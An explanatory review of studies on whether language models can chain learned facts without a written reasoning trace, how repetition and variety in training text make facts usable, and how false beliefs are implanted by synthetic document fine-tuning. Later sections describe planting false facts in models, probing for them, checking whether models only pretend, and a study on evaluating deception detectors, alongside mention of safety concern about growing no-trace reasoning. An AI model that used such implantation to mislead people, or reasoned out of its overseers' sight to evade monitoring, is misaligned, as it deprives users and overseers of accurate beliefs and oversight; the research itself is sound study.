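Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented couples. Russ, for instance, is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 trios of two spouses and a city, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 trios, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn to chain the two facts. For the other 243, the models saw the marriage and the birthplace only in separate documents.

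The four models did well on the 243 new trios when they could write out their reasoning before answering questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. When they had to answer directly, all four performed at chance, even though they could state each fact separately. For Llama and Qwen, the loss on the right answers was about the same as on answers shuffled at random between questions. The models therefore showed no sign of combining the facts internally.

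Layer order cannot be the whole reason. If facts were scattered evenly through the network, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 by training the marriages into the layers up to 12 and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, freezing the other layers each time. Accuracy without a reasoning trace stayed at chance. Rewarding a middle layer for representing the spouse did not help either, because the model learned to do this for the couples in its training data but not for new ones.

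Replacing one invented fact with a real one did help. In another experiment, Llama 3 was fine-tuned on the favourite programming languages of fictional people, for example Scala, and then had to name the creator of a person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly without a reasoning trace. It knew the real facts only about 65% of the time, so it succeeded in roughly 31% of the cases where it had both facts. Because the people did not exist, no document could have contained the answers.

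This is some of the best evidence for the common observation. The model could use a fact it had met throughout pretraining as the final step of an inference it did not write out, but it could not do this with a freshly fine-tuned fact, even though it recalled that fact almost perfectly. Balesni and colleagues found the difference surprising and left it unexplained.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The training data included two-hop chains built from 38,000 of these facts, while the other 2,000 appeared only in isolation. The transformer eventually got new chains right whenever the final fact came from the 38,000, but accuracy stayed near chance when it came from the other 2,000, however long training went on.

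The reason seems to be which layers do the lookup. When the transformer learns a fact in isolation, the name "Hallsey" enters at the first layer, the lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. In a two-hop question, a representation of "Hallsey" forms around layer 5. The layers above would then have to do the lookup, and training has not taught them to do it for this fact. Zhang and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear formula to the step from layer 5 to the output. The formula fit almost perfectly for single facts and much worse for two-hop questions, where the upper layers have to do more than pass on an answer.

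They then ran the same four layers twice, so that the intermediate result went back through the layers that could look up facts. Accuracy rose to 97% on chains that ended in an isolated fact, and to 84% when both facts were isolated. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%.

This fits the results with Scala and Showing. Ordinary text often mentions Scala in the middle of a thought, whereas the models were trained on Hay's birthplace only in sentences that began with Hay. But Zhang and colleagues used a tiny transformer, and nobody has traced the same failure layer by layer in the models that Balesni and colleagues used.

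The sequence of lookups described above may also be too simple for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) decoded the hidden states of two older models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, on questions about real facts. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity, which became readable at layer 5.6. They suggest that the early layers recall many related entities at once and that later layers pick among them. They did not see this reversed order in two-hop questions, so the simpler account may still be right for those.

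Models can also fail when the facts are real. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B failed on 41% of the two-hop questions and 59% of the four-hop questions for which it had learned every fact.

### Facts that share a document

Balesni and colleagues found two other conditions in which Llama 3 could combine their invented facts to answer some two-hop questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. In one, they fine-tuned the model on documents that always contained both facts about a couple. In the other, they did no fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, mixed in with those of ten other couples.

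Success when the two facts share a training document is weaker evidence of reasoning than success when they share a prompt. If "Russ" and "Showing" always appear in the same document, the training loss rewards the model for predicting one from the other, and it can learn the link without going through Hay. Whether or not the model reasons through Hay, the practical advice for getting it to connect two facts is to state them together.

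Developers commonly pack several documents into one training sequence to save computing time. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, tested whether packing helps a model connect the documents. They further trained three small open models on Wikipedia articles from two sets of multi-hop questions, packing between one and ten articles into each sequence. The models then had to answer the questions without any documents in the prompt.

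Packing raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the HotpotQA set from 57%, when it trained on single articles, to 68%, when it trained on six at a time. In the other set, its accuracy rose from 62% to 79%. With ten articles at a time, however, the models more often garbled the articles they recalled.

Prato and colleagues ran two further tests with Gemma 2 2B. Most of the gain disappeared when they stopped the model from attending across article boundaries. The gain also vanished when they kept the same articles next to each other in every pass through the data, and the model then invented the contents of articles about twice as often as with no packing. These results suggest that a model benefits from reading a fact next to other relevant facts, provided that those other facts change between passes.

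The models wrote out the articles they remembered before answering, so the experiment did not test reasoning without written steps, even though the paper calls it latent reasoning. The researchers also grouped articles using the lists that came with each question, which already show which articles belong together. Web text has no such lists, and grouping articles at random would probably help less.

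### What frontier models can do without a trace

Most of the failures above come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested newer models on real facts, asking, for example, which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. He chose combinations of facts unlikely to appear in any document and required the models to answer immediately.

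GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%. The Opus 4 and Gemini scores include a boost from ending the prompt with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, which are unrelated to the question but give the network more positions at which to compute. Without filler, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that it seriously inflated the results.

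He also put the facts in the prompt, giving Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the possible facts for each step and repeating the problem and the tables. The model then answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The same model did worse than Opus 4's 31% on two-hop questions when it had to rely on its weights, even though it could state the single facts 99.7% of the time. Chaining through a table is an easy form of reasoning because it requires only matching strings. Still, this is the same comparison as in Lampinen's experiments, with a much stronger model and well-known facts, and putting the facts in the prompt again gave better results.

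By September 2026 the limit had moved further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, most of them newly invented. One family of questions shows what each extra step costs. The model had to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one whose name a certain airport bears:

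| The airport serves | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test was small and informal, but a broader measurement is consistent with it. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, measures how long a human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time without writing out its reasoning. This time horizon was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled roughly every year since 2019, a trend that would reach about 25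 minutes in 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra is probably at 15 to 40 minutes already, with especially large gains on tasks that need sequential steps.

Astra's design may be part of the reason. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that the model uses "recurrent depth", which means running some layers more than once. This is essentially the repair that worked in Zhang and colleagues' small transformer. Subramani also leans towards this explanation, but says OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, not recurrence. Comparing Astra with Sol cannot settle the question, since the two finished products surely differ in other ways too.

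These results overturn the general claim that language models cannot chain learned facts without writing them down. They don't contradict the finding about fine-tuned facts, because Greenblatt and Subramani both used facts that the models had learned in pretraining. It is not known whether Astra could silently work out where Russ's spouse comes from after a few rounds of fine-tuning on separate documents. It might well succeed if looping is what helps, since looping helped most with facts that the small transformer had seen only in isolation.

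### Why fine-tuning is a poor stand-in for the web

The experiments with invented facts compare a retrieved fact with one that the model has only just learned. The common observation is about ingrained facts, which a short round of fine-tuning does not produce. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 1,000 steps with at most 16 examples per step, for a total of no more than 16,000 examples, many of them repeats. This is a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data.

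The kind of training text matters as well as the amount. In the experiment with invented couples, all 30 wordings came from templates and stated the same fact about Hay. Real text about an island would sometimes depend on the ferry timetable without stating it, as in "She had planned to leave Corran's birthplace on Sunday, so she was stuck until the Monday boat." To predict the end of that sentence, a network has to connect Corran to Hallsey and Hallsey to the ferry in a single pass. Training on many such sentences would teach the upper layers to use the ferry fact, which training only on templates about the ferry cannot do.

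Greenblatt's results contain a hint of this. On a subset of two-hop questions built around facts he considered more prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%. But Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53%, and he has only a tentative explanation.

Fine-tuning imitates pretraining adequately in some respects. In the experiment with programming languages, the fine-tuned fact worked well enough as the first step of a chain, although the researchers did not paraphrase it. Some failures seen after fine-tuning also occur after pretraining. Balesni and colleagues point out that other researchers have found the reversal curse in models pretrained on natural text. A model could therefore be trained on a thousand pages that begin with Edith Corran and end with Hallsey, and still be unable to name a painter from Hallsey unless one of those pages is in its prompt.

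## How repetition and variety make a learned fact usable

Facts that a model has learned well have usually appeared in its training data both often and in varied forms. A thousand pages that all begin with Edith Corran and end with Hallsey provide repetition but little variety. Experiments that separate the two suggest that repetition mainly helps a model recite a fact, and that doing much else with the fact requires variety or examples of it in use.

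### How often a fact appears

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in two large question sets. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

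That is roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. If the trend held exactly, ten new pages about a fact that already had ten would add about three points, and ten new pages about a fact that had 10,000 would add almost nothing. Collecting more of the web may not help much with rare facts either, since largely the same facts were rare in the five training collections that Kandpal and colleagues compared.

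Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell considerably on questions that had originally had many such documents. The document counts are rough. Of 300 documents the researchers checked by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

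*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 38 models recall scholarly references. A model's size and the frequency of the topic together explained 60% of the variation in recall among 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within a single family. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with how often the training text mentions an entity and, to a lesser extent, with how often it uses the exact name in the question. In *LMEnt* (2025), frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned and which it later forgot. When a fact first appears may also matter.

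All these studies measure whether a model can state a fact. They don't show whether it can reason with the fact, or whether a thousand copies of one sentence would work as well as a thousand different pages.

### Five versions against 1,350 repetitions

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li controlled both repetition and variety by inventing 100,000 people. Each six-sentence biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and then tested them on questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

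| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five per person, reworded, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

More repetition did not make up for the lack of variety. A larger model trained on the single biographies 1,350 times could reproduce them almost perfectly but answered almost none of the questions correctly.

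The training loss explains why. If the employer always comes fifth, the network can predict it from the four sentences before it, in effect learning that whoever was born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT works at Meta. It never has to connect the employer with the person's name, which is all that a question provides. The birth date, which always came straight after the name, was the only attribute that the model with single biographies often got right (33%).

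Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with a probe, a linear classifier that predicts a fact from the model's hidden state. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the probe could rarely identify the employer before the word immediately preceding it. When the model had trained on five reworded and reordered versions, the probe could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them. Similarly, if every page about Hallsey described the harbour and then the ferries, a model might tie "Sundays" to the description of the harbour and have trouble with a question that mentioned only the island.

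A model can also learn to use facts it has read in only one version if it trains on varied versions of similar facts. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and left the first group with one biography each. Accuracy on the first group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model apparently learned from the celebrity biographies to attach facts to names, and then did so for everyone. Adding Wikipedia articles and books instead did not have this effect, so the varied text has to resemble the text whose facts it is meant to make usable. Mixing questions and answers about half the people into the original training also worked, and the model reached 86.6% accuracy on the other half with only one biography per person.

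A real model could therefore be better able to use an obscure fact than we would expect from the fact's few appearances in training. The web contains many varied accounts of islands and ferries, and a model trained on them may store a single sentence about Hallsey in a usable form.

### Facts that a model could state but not compare

Being able to answer a direct question is still a long way from reasoning. In Part 3.2 of the series, also from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li started from a model that could give nearly everyone's birth date and subject of study, and fine-tuned it on questions that required one more step. They gave each of the 100 subjects an arbitrary rank so that the model could compare them. In some cases the model had to answer at once, and in others it first wrote down the relevant facts, such as "October; September". These are the results after fine-tuning on examples about 50,000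 people:

| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Does this person's subject rank higher than that one's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how many places do their subjects differ? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

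The 95.3% is a modest result, because the task only requires sorting twelve months into odd and even. With examples about 10,000 people, the model scored only 76%. When it had to compare subjects, its accuracy stayed close to chance even with 2.5 million examples. Practice at writing the facts down did not help the model answer without writing them down.

In the same research, GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in its prompt was even without writing out the sum. But when it had to judge from learned birth dates which of two celebrities born between 1900 and 1910 was older, it was right only 52.3% of the time, although it could state 99% of the birth dates in the wider test. The tasks differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, in which models usually reasoned better from facts in the prompt than from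 learned facts.

Finding a person from their attributes was harder still. Accuracy was near zero even when the question gave all six attributes and the training text included five reshuffled biographies with the full name at the start of every sentence. The models succeeded only if some attributes came before the name in training. This is the reversal curse again, and it shows that the kind of variety matters, since rewording and shuffling didn't help when the name always came before the attributes.

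GPT-4 had the same difficulty with real text. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. But it could find a preceding Bible verse by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. Many copies of the Bible on the web put the number before each verse, so the model could recall every verse in the forward direction, from its number.

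Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that such limits are inherent in generative language models now looks too strong for comparison and classification. Frontier models now answer many of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, which also require a model to use learned facts without writing out its reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li's results are better evidence about what ordinary training does for small models.

### Composition after very long training

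Much longer training can produce some of the missing abilities. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop chains built from 38,000 of them, the kind of mix that Zhang and colleagues later used. After 14,000 steps, the model had memorised almost all its training data but got at most 9.2% of new chains right. When they kept training for about 50 times as long, its accuracy on new chains rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

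They propose that the network learns to chain because chaining takes less storage than memorising. With 7.2 training chains for each of the 38,000 facts, a network that memorises everything has to store about 274,000 chains as well as the 40,000 facts. A network that chains needs one copy of the facts in its lower layers, for the first hop, and at most one more in its upper layers, for the second, so it stores no more than 80,000 items. The training program also penalises large weights, which gradually pushes the network towards the solution that needs less storage.

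In this small world, the transformer learned to use facts in new chains sooner when it trained on more chains per fact, as predicted. With 18 chains per fact, it got 96.7% of new chains right before it had finished memorising the training chains. Adding more facts while keeping the ratio fixed increased the total amount of data but made no such difference.

As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the transformer's upper layers never learned the 2,000 facts that appeared only in isolation, so it could not chain them even after two million training steps. It could, however, tell which of two people was older, even when their ages had appeared only as isolated facts. For this task it looks up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

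Allen-Zhu and Li's results on comparison may differ from those of Wang and colleagues because the training differed. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their model on facts first, then froze most of its weights and trained it to compare those facts. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on facts and comparisons together for a very long time.

Wang and colleagues also tested a harder kind of comparison, which gave one of the clearest results in favour of facts stored in the weights. They left out some people's ages and included only comparisons between these people and others. To compare two people of unknown age, a model had to find two suitable intermediaries among thousands of facts. The transformer was right 99.3% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the facts in their prompts, scored at most 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Gemini did worse when allowed to write out its reasoning,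 mostly because it concluded that the question had no answer.

When the researchers looked inside the transformer, they found that it had inferred most of the missing ages during training. It had therefore done much of the search before anyone asked a question, while the prompted models had to do all of it when answering. This is good evidence that reasoning done in advance can be valuable. The comparison was rather uneven, though, because it set a network trained only on this task against general models from 2024, with up to 28,000 facts on average in the prompt.

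It is also unclear how much grokking would help with facts introduced later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes grokking as fitting memorised facts into a reasoning path the network has already formed, and reports that grokked transformers transferred their ability to new facts less well than expected. Someone who publishes one page about Hallsey can't assume that a model will have trained on it thousands of times.

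### Documents that show how to reason

The grokking results raise the possibility that a model's ability to use a fact depends on how often the training text demonstrates the relevant kind of reasoning, rather than how often it states the fact. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* by tracing a model's answers back to the training documents that influenced them.

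The exact way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how the answer changes. That is far too expensive for millions of documents, so the team used an approximation called an influence function:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its loss on document x, and f is the log-probability of its answer. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the current weights, and so how far one document can move them. The score is high if training on the document moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

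Ruis and colleagues scored five million training documents for two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though documents elsewhere in the sample contained some of the answers. The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used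 different numbers, while the models mostly drew on separate documents for each factual question.

The five million documents were only a sample of the training data, so they may not have included the ones most important for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the influential documents they found were so clearly relevant. Another limitation is that they tested only elementary mathematics. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports their findings in a different way, by showing that training first on abstract, structured data made later training on language, code and mathematics more effective.

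The mathematical questions gave the numbers in the prompt, so the models were applying a learned procedure to retrieved facts. This is good evidence that models do more than summarise what they read. A model could likewise learn from many railway and airline timetables how to plan around a missing service, and apply this to a notice about Hallsey that it had never seen. None of the questions tested whether a model applies such procedures as readily to facts it has to recall.

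### Rewriting a few pages many times

Allen-Zhu and Li recommended that developers rewrite rare but important documents in several ways before training on them. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested this on single facts in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. One invented fact was that Zorvathine, a metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. They fine-tuned the models either on one sentence repeated in two formats or on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and a consequence.

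They then asked, for instance, whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, and graded each answer twice. Strict grading required the right conclusion, that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the fact without reaching a conclusion. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones after training on the repeated sentence, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples.

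An answer that passes only the lenient test is very close to what people complain about when they say a model summarises a fact instead of reasoning with it. Here the fact came from the weights, so models can repeat learned facts without using them, just as they can with retrieved facts. This can happen when the training text for a learned fact was too uniform.

Training eight times as long on the repeated sentence did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. In another test, training on 24 examples that only restated the fact or asked for it, without working out its consequences, cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. Variety therefore helps even when the training text contains none of the reasoning. Some of the benefit may come from smaller changes to the weights, since repeating one sentence changed them more than the same number of steps on varied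 text.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about paraphrases. Repeating the original text helped up to about 20 exposures, then did harm because the model overfitted to the exact wording. Paraphrases delayed the harm until about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion weights. Repetition did nearly as well as paraphrasing on questions requiring inference when each training step mixed in more general text, which also prevents overfitting.

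For whole books, paraphrasing seems to be too weak. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, found that repeatedly rephrasing a small collection soon stopped helping much. They developed a method called EntiGraph that produces more varied text in two steps:

1. A language model lists the people, places and concepts in a document.
2. For every pair and every group of three on the list, it writes a new text about how they are related in the document.

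If the source were a guide to Hallsey, the first step might list the ferry, the Monday market and the island's only vet. The second would produce one text about the ferry and the market, another about the ferry and the vet, and so on. These texts would bring together facts that are many pages apart in the guide.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to turn 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens) into 455 million tokens of new text. They trained Llama 3 8B on this text and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals. Accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of new text. Training on all of it improved the model's accuracy without access to the originals by 80% as much as making the originals available during the test did.

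Training on 350 generated tokens for every original token still did not quite match giving the model access to the books. The two methods worked best together, as the trained model with retrieval outperformed the original model with retrieval. As with the generated text that Lampinen and colleagues used, some of the reasoning may have happened in context before training, since GPT-4 Turbo had the books in its prompt when it generated the text.

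### What new facts can displace

Adding facts by fine-tuning can also make a model state false ones. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3 on twenty invented facts, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when trained only on repeated sentences, and 46% when trained on varied examples. Further tests showed that the difference came mainly from the training text for the later facts. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while changing the text for the earlier fact made no clear difference.

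Many of the wrong answers were hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) that drew on the newer training. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts for which the model trained on repeated sentences now failed every question. In 69% of its wrong answers about these facts, the model included material from a later fact, as if it had answered a question about the Hallsey ferry with the melting point of Zorvathine.

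Varied examples reduced the forgetting but did not stop the model from getting worse at other tasks. After the model was trained on twenty facts, its score on a small test of mathematics, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81% to 62%. Its accuracy on questions that required using new, invented facts from the prompt also fell, from 83% to 74%.

These facts were especially hard to learn because most of them contradicted what the model had already learned. Models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, according to earlier work that O'Neill and colleagues cite, including a 2024 paper by Zorik Gekhman and others.

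The weights still held some trace of the forgotten facts. Training on a fact had raised the log-probability of the sentence that stated it, and typically about 69% of that increase remained when the model could no longer answer any question about the fact. The model may have kept part of the fact but lost the ability to retrieve it.

### Facts that a model has but fails to recall

*Thinking to recall*, a Google Research paper also led by Gekhman, tested whether a reasoning trace can help a model recall facts of this kind. The researchers used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and asked each one 2,000 factual questions, most of which needed no chaining. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. This shows whether a model can produce the answer at all, since a model that is right 3% of the time has a 95% chance of being right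 at least once in 100 attempts.

All three models reached more correct answers with reasoning on, in some cases nearly twice as many. The gains were no larger for the minority of questions that required several steps, so reasoning seems to have helped mainly with recall. Tests that don't let a model reason before answering can therefore underestimate what it has learned.

Part of the benefit came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Very long filler eventually reduced the benefit, and no amount of filler worked as well as real reasoning.

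The rest came from related facts that the model wrote down. With reasoning off, Gemini named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. The researchers then turned reasoning off again and put the list in the prompt with the answer removed, and Gemini still answered correctly. Meaningless text of the same length did not help. On one of the two sets of questions, short lists of recalled facts worked as well as the full reasoning traces they came from.

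A trace can also introduce false claims into the context. On the harder set of questions, 41.4% of Gemini's answers were correct when every factual claim it had written in the trace was true, but only 26.4% were correct when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the trace and the answer, which accounts for some of the gap. But a smaller gap remained between traces for the same question, so a false claim in the trace seems to make a false answer more likely.

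## Tests of whether a model believes what it was told or trained on

A model can state a claim and draw conclusions from it without believing it. Suppose a prompt says that cakes should bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F. A model might write a recipe with the higher temperature but return to 350°F when the user asks if it is sure. If its training text had recommended 450°F thousands of times, it might defend that temperature instead.

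*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures *belief depth*, which is how closely an implanted fact resembles knowledge from ordinary pretraining. "Belief" here refers only to what a model does and what its hidden states look like. Belief depth has three parts: generality, or whether the model uses the fact in related tasks; robustness, or whether it maintains the fact under doubt and argument; and internal representation, or whether its hidden states represent the fact the way they represent true facts.

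| Part | Test | Example with the 450°F fact |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Generality | Causal implication | Advise a commercial bakery on heat safety |
| Generality | Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from guessed quantities) | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment |
| Robustness | Instruction to doubt | Answer from common sense, after a warning that recent training included something false |
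| Robustness | Self-critique | Find the errors in a text that recommends 450°F |
| Robustness | Debate | Defend 450°F for four turns against a second model |
| Internal representation | Linear probe | A classifier reads the model's hidden state for the 450°F claim and labels it true or false |

The generality tests never mention the fact. To use it in the maintenance estimate, a model has to work out that hotter ovens wear out sooner.

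### A persuasive prompt against 40,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Nine were egregious, such as the cake temperature or a law of gravity with an inverse cube instead of an inverse square. Five were subtle, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The other ten concerned recent events, half from before the end of the model's training data and half from after it. They compared three methods:

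- *Prompting.* Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation), each as convincing as possible. The researchers used whichever worked best.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).* A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that all treated the fact as true. Llama then trained on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.
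- *Direct editing.* A program called AlphaEdit looked for the layer that stores an association, such as the one between baking cakes and 350°F, and changed the weights there to produce 450°F.

On the generality tests, prompting did about as well as SDF, even though the SDF documents came to about 20 million tokens per fact. Direct editing mostly failed. The prompted model used the fact in tasks that did not ask about it, which is evidence against the common observation as a claim about habit. As in the experiments on repetition, varied documents helped SDF on these tests.

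The prompted model and the SDF model could give similar answers. One subtle fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios, a discovery credited to an invented Dr Elena Marconi. In the transcripts, when asked whether a finance degree should require courses in psychology, both models said yes and cited Marconi's research.

Another transcript suggests that the Fermi test can reward mentioning a fact as well as reasoning with it. The models had to estimate the tuition revenue from certain graduate programmes in finance and psychology. The SDF model estimated $66 million. The prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci effect as a reason for growing interest in such programmes, then estimated $23 million. The directly edited model, which did not use the fact, estimated $23.4 million. The language model that graded the answers had instructions to look for specific details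 of the false fact, so an answer could score well even if the fact had no effect on the number. One transcript can't show how often this happened.

### Which facts survive a challenge

The prompted and SDF models responded differently when the researchers challenged the false facts. One of these was that Kansas voters had approved a constitutional amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when they had rejected it. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what they actually believed. The prompted model answered that the amendment had failed, but the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In debates, prompted models often gave up their facts, while SDF models defended theirs with supporting details from their training documents.

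More reasoning did not help the SDF models find the truth. The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It switched between the implanted fact and the true one in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. In one trace about cakes, it described 350°F as common advice but still settled on 450°F.

SDF was least reliable for egregiously false facts. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. How well SDF implanted a fact depended on how likely the original model had considered the false answer, which accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests.

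The instruction to doubt may be a harder test for a prompted model than for an SDF model. A prompted model that is told it has been misled can easily suspect the fact in its prompt, whereas an SDF model would have to consider everything it learned in training. SDF models trained with the final recipe could rarely identify the implanted fact when asked. The debates are fairer in this respect because the opponent attacks the false fact directly, and prompted models still did worse than SDF models.

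Slocum and colleagues also checked whether the SDF models were only pretending. They told an ordinary Llama model to pretend that a fact was true. It did well on direct questions, but poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. It was also much less likely than the SDF models to repeat subtle falsehoods, or false accounts of events before the cutoff, when a wrong answer would cause real harm.

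This makes pretence less likely but does not rule it out. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking a belief implanted by SDF is about as hard as checking any of a model's other beliefs, and raises the same worries about role-play and context. It also suggests that whether a belief stays consistent across contexts depends mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it. The gravity result fits this, since 40,000 documents were not enough to make the model believe that claim in every setting.

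### What probes find inside the model

Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of probe, and only the stricter kind distinguished prompted facts from trained ones. They trained a standard probe on Llama's hidden states for 200 true and false statements about unrelated topics, such as whether a certain airline was a company or a plant. This probe usually labelled the false version of an implanted fact true and the real version false, whether the fact came from a prompt or from SDF. The main exceptions were the most egregious facts.

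For the stricter test, they used SDF to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 facts they had not implanted, trained a probe on all but one of the 60, and tested it on the one left out. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting recent training.

These adversarial probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, whichever method was used. The exceptions were all five SDF facts about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. Prompted facts therefore look different from genuine knowledge inside the model, but so do most of the false facts that the model learned from 40,000 documents.

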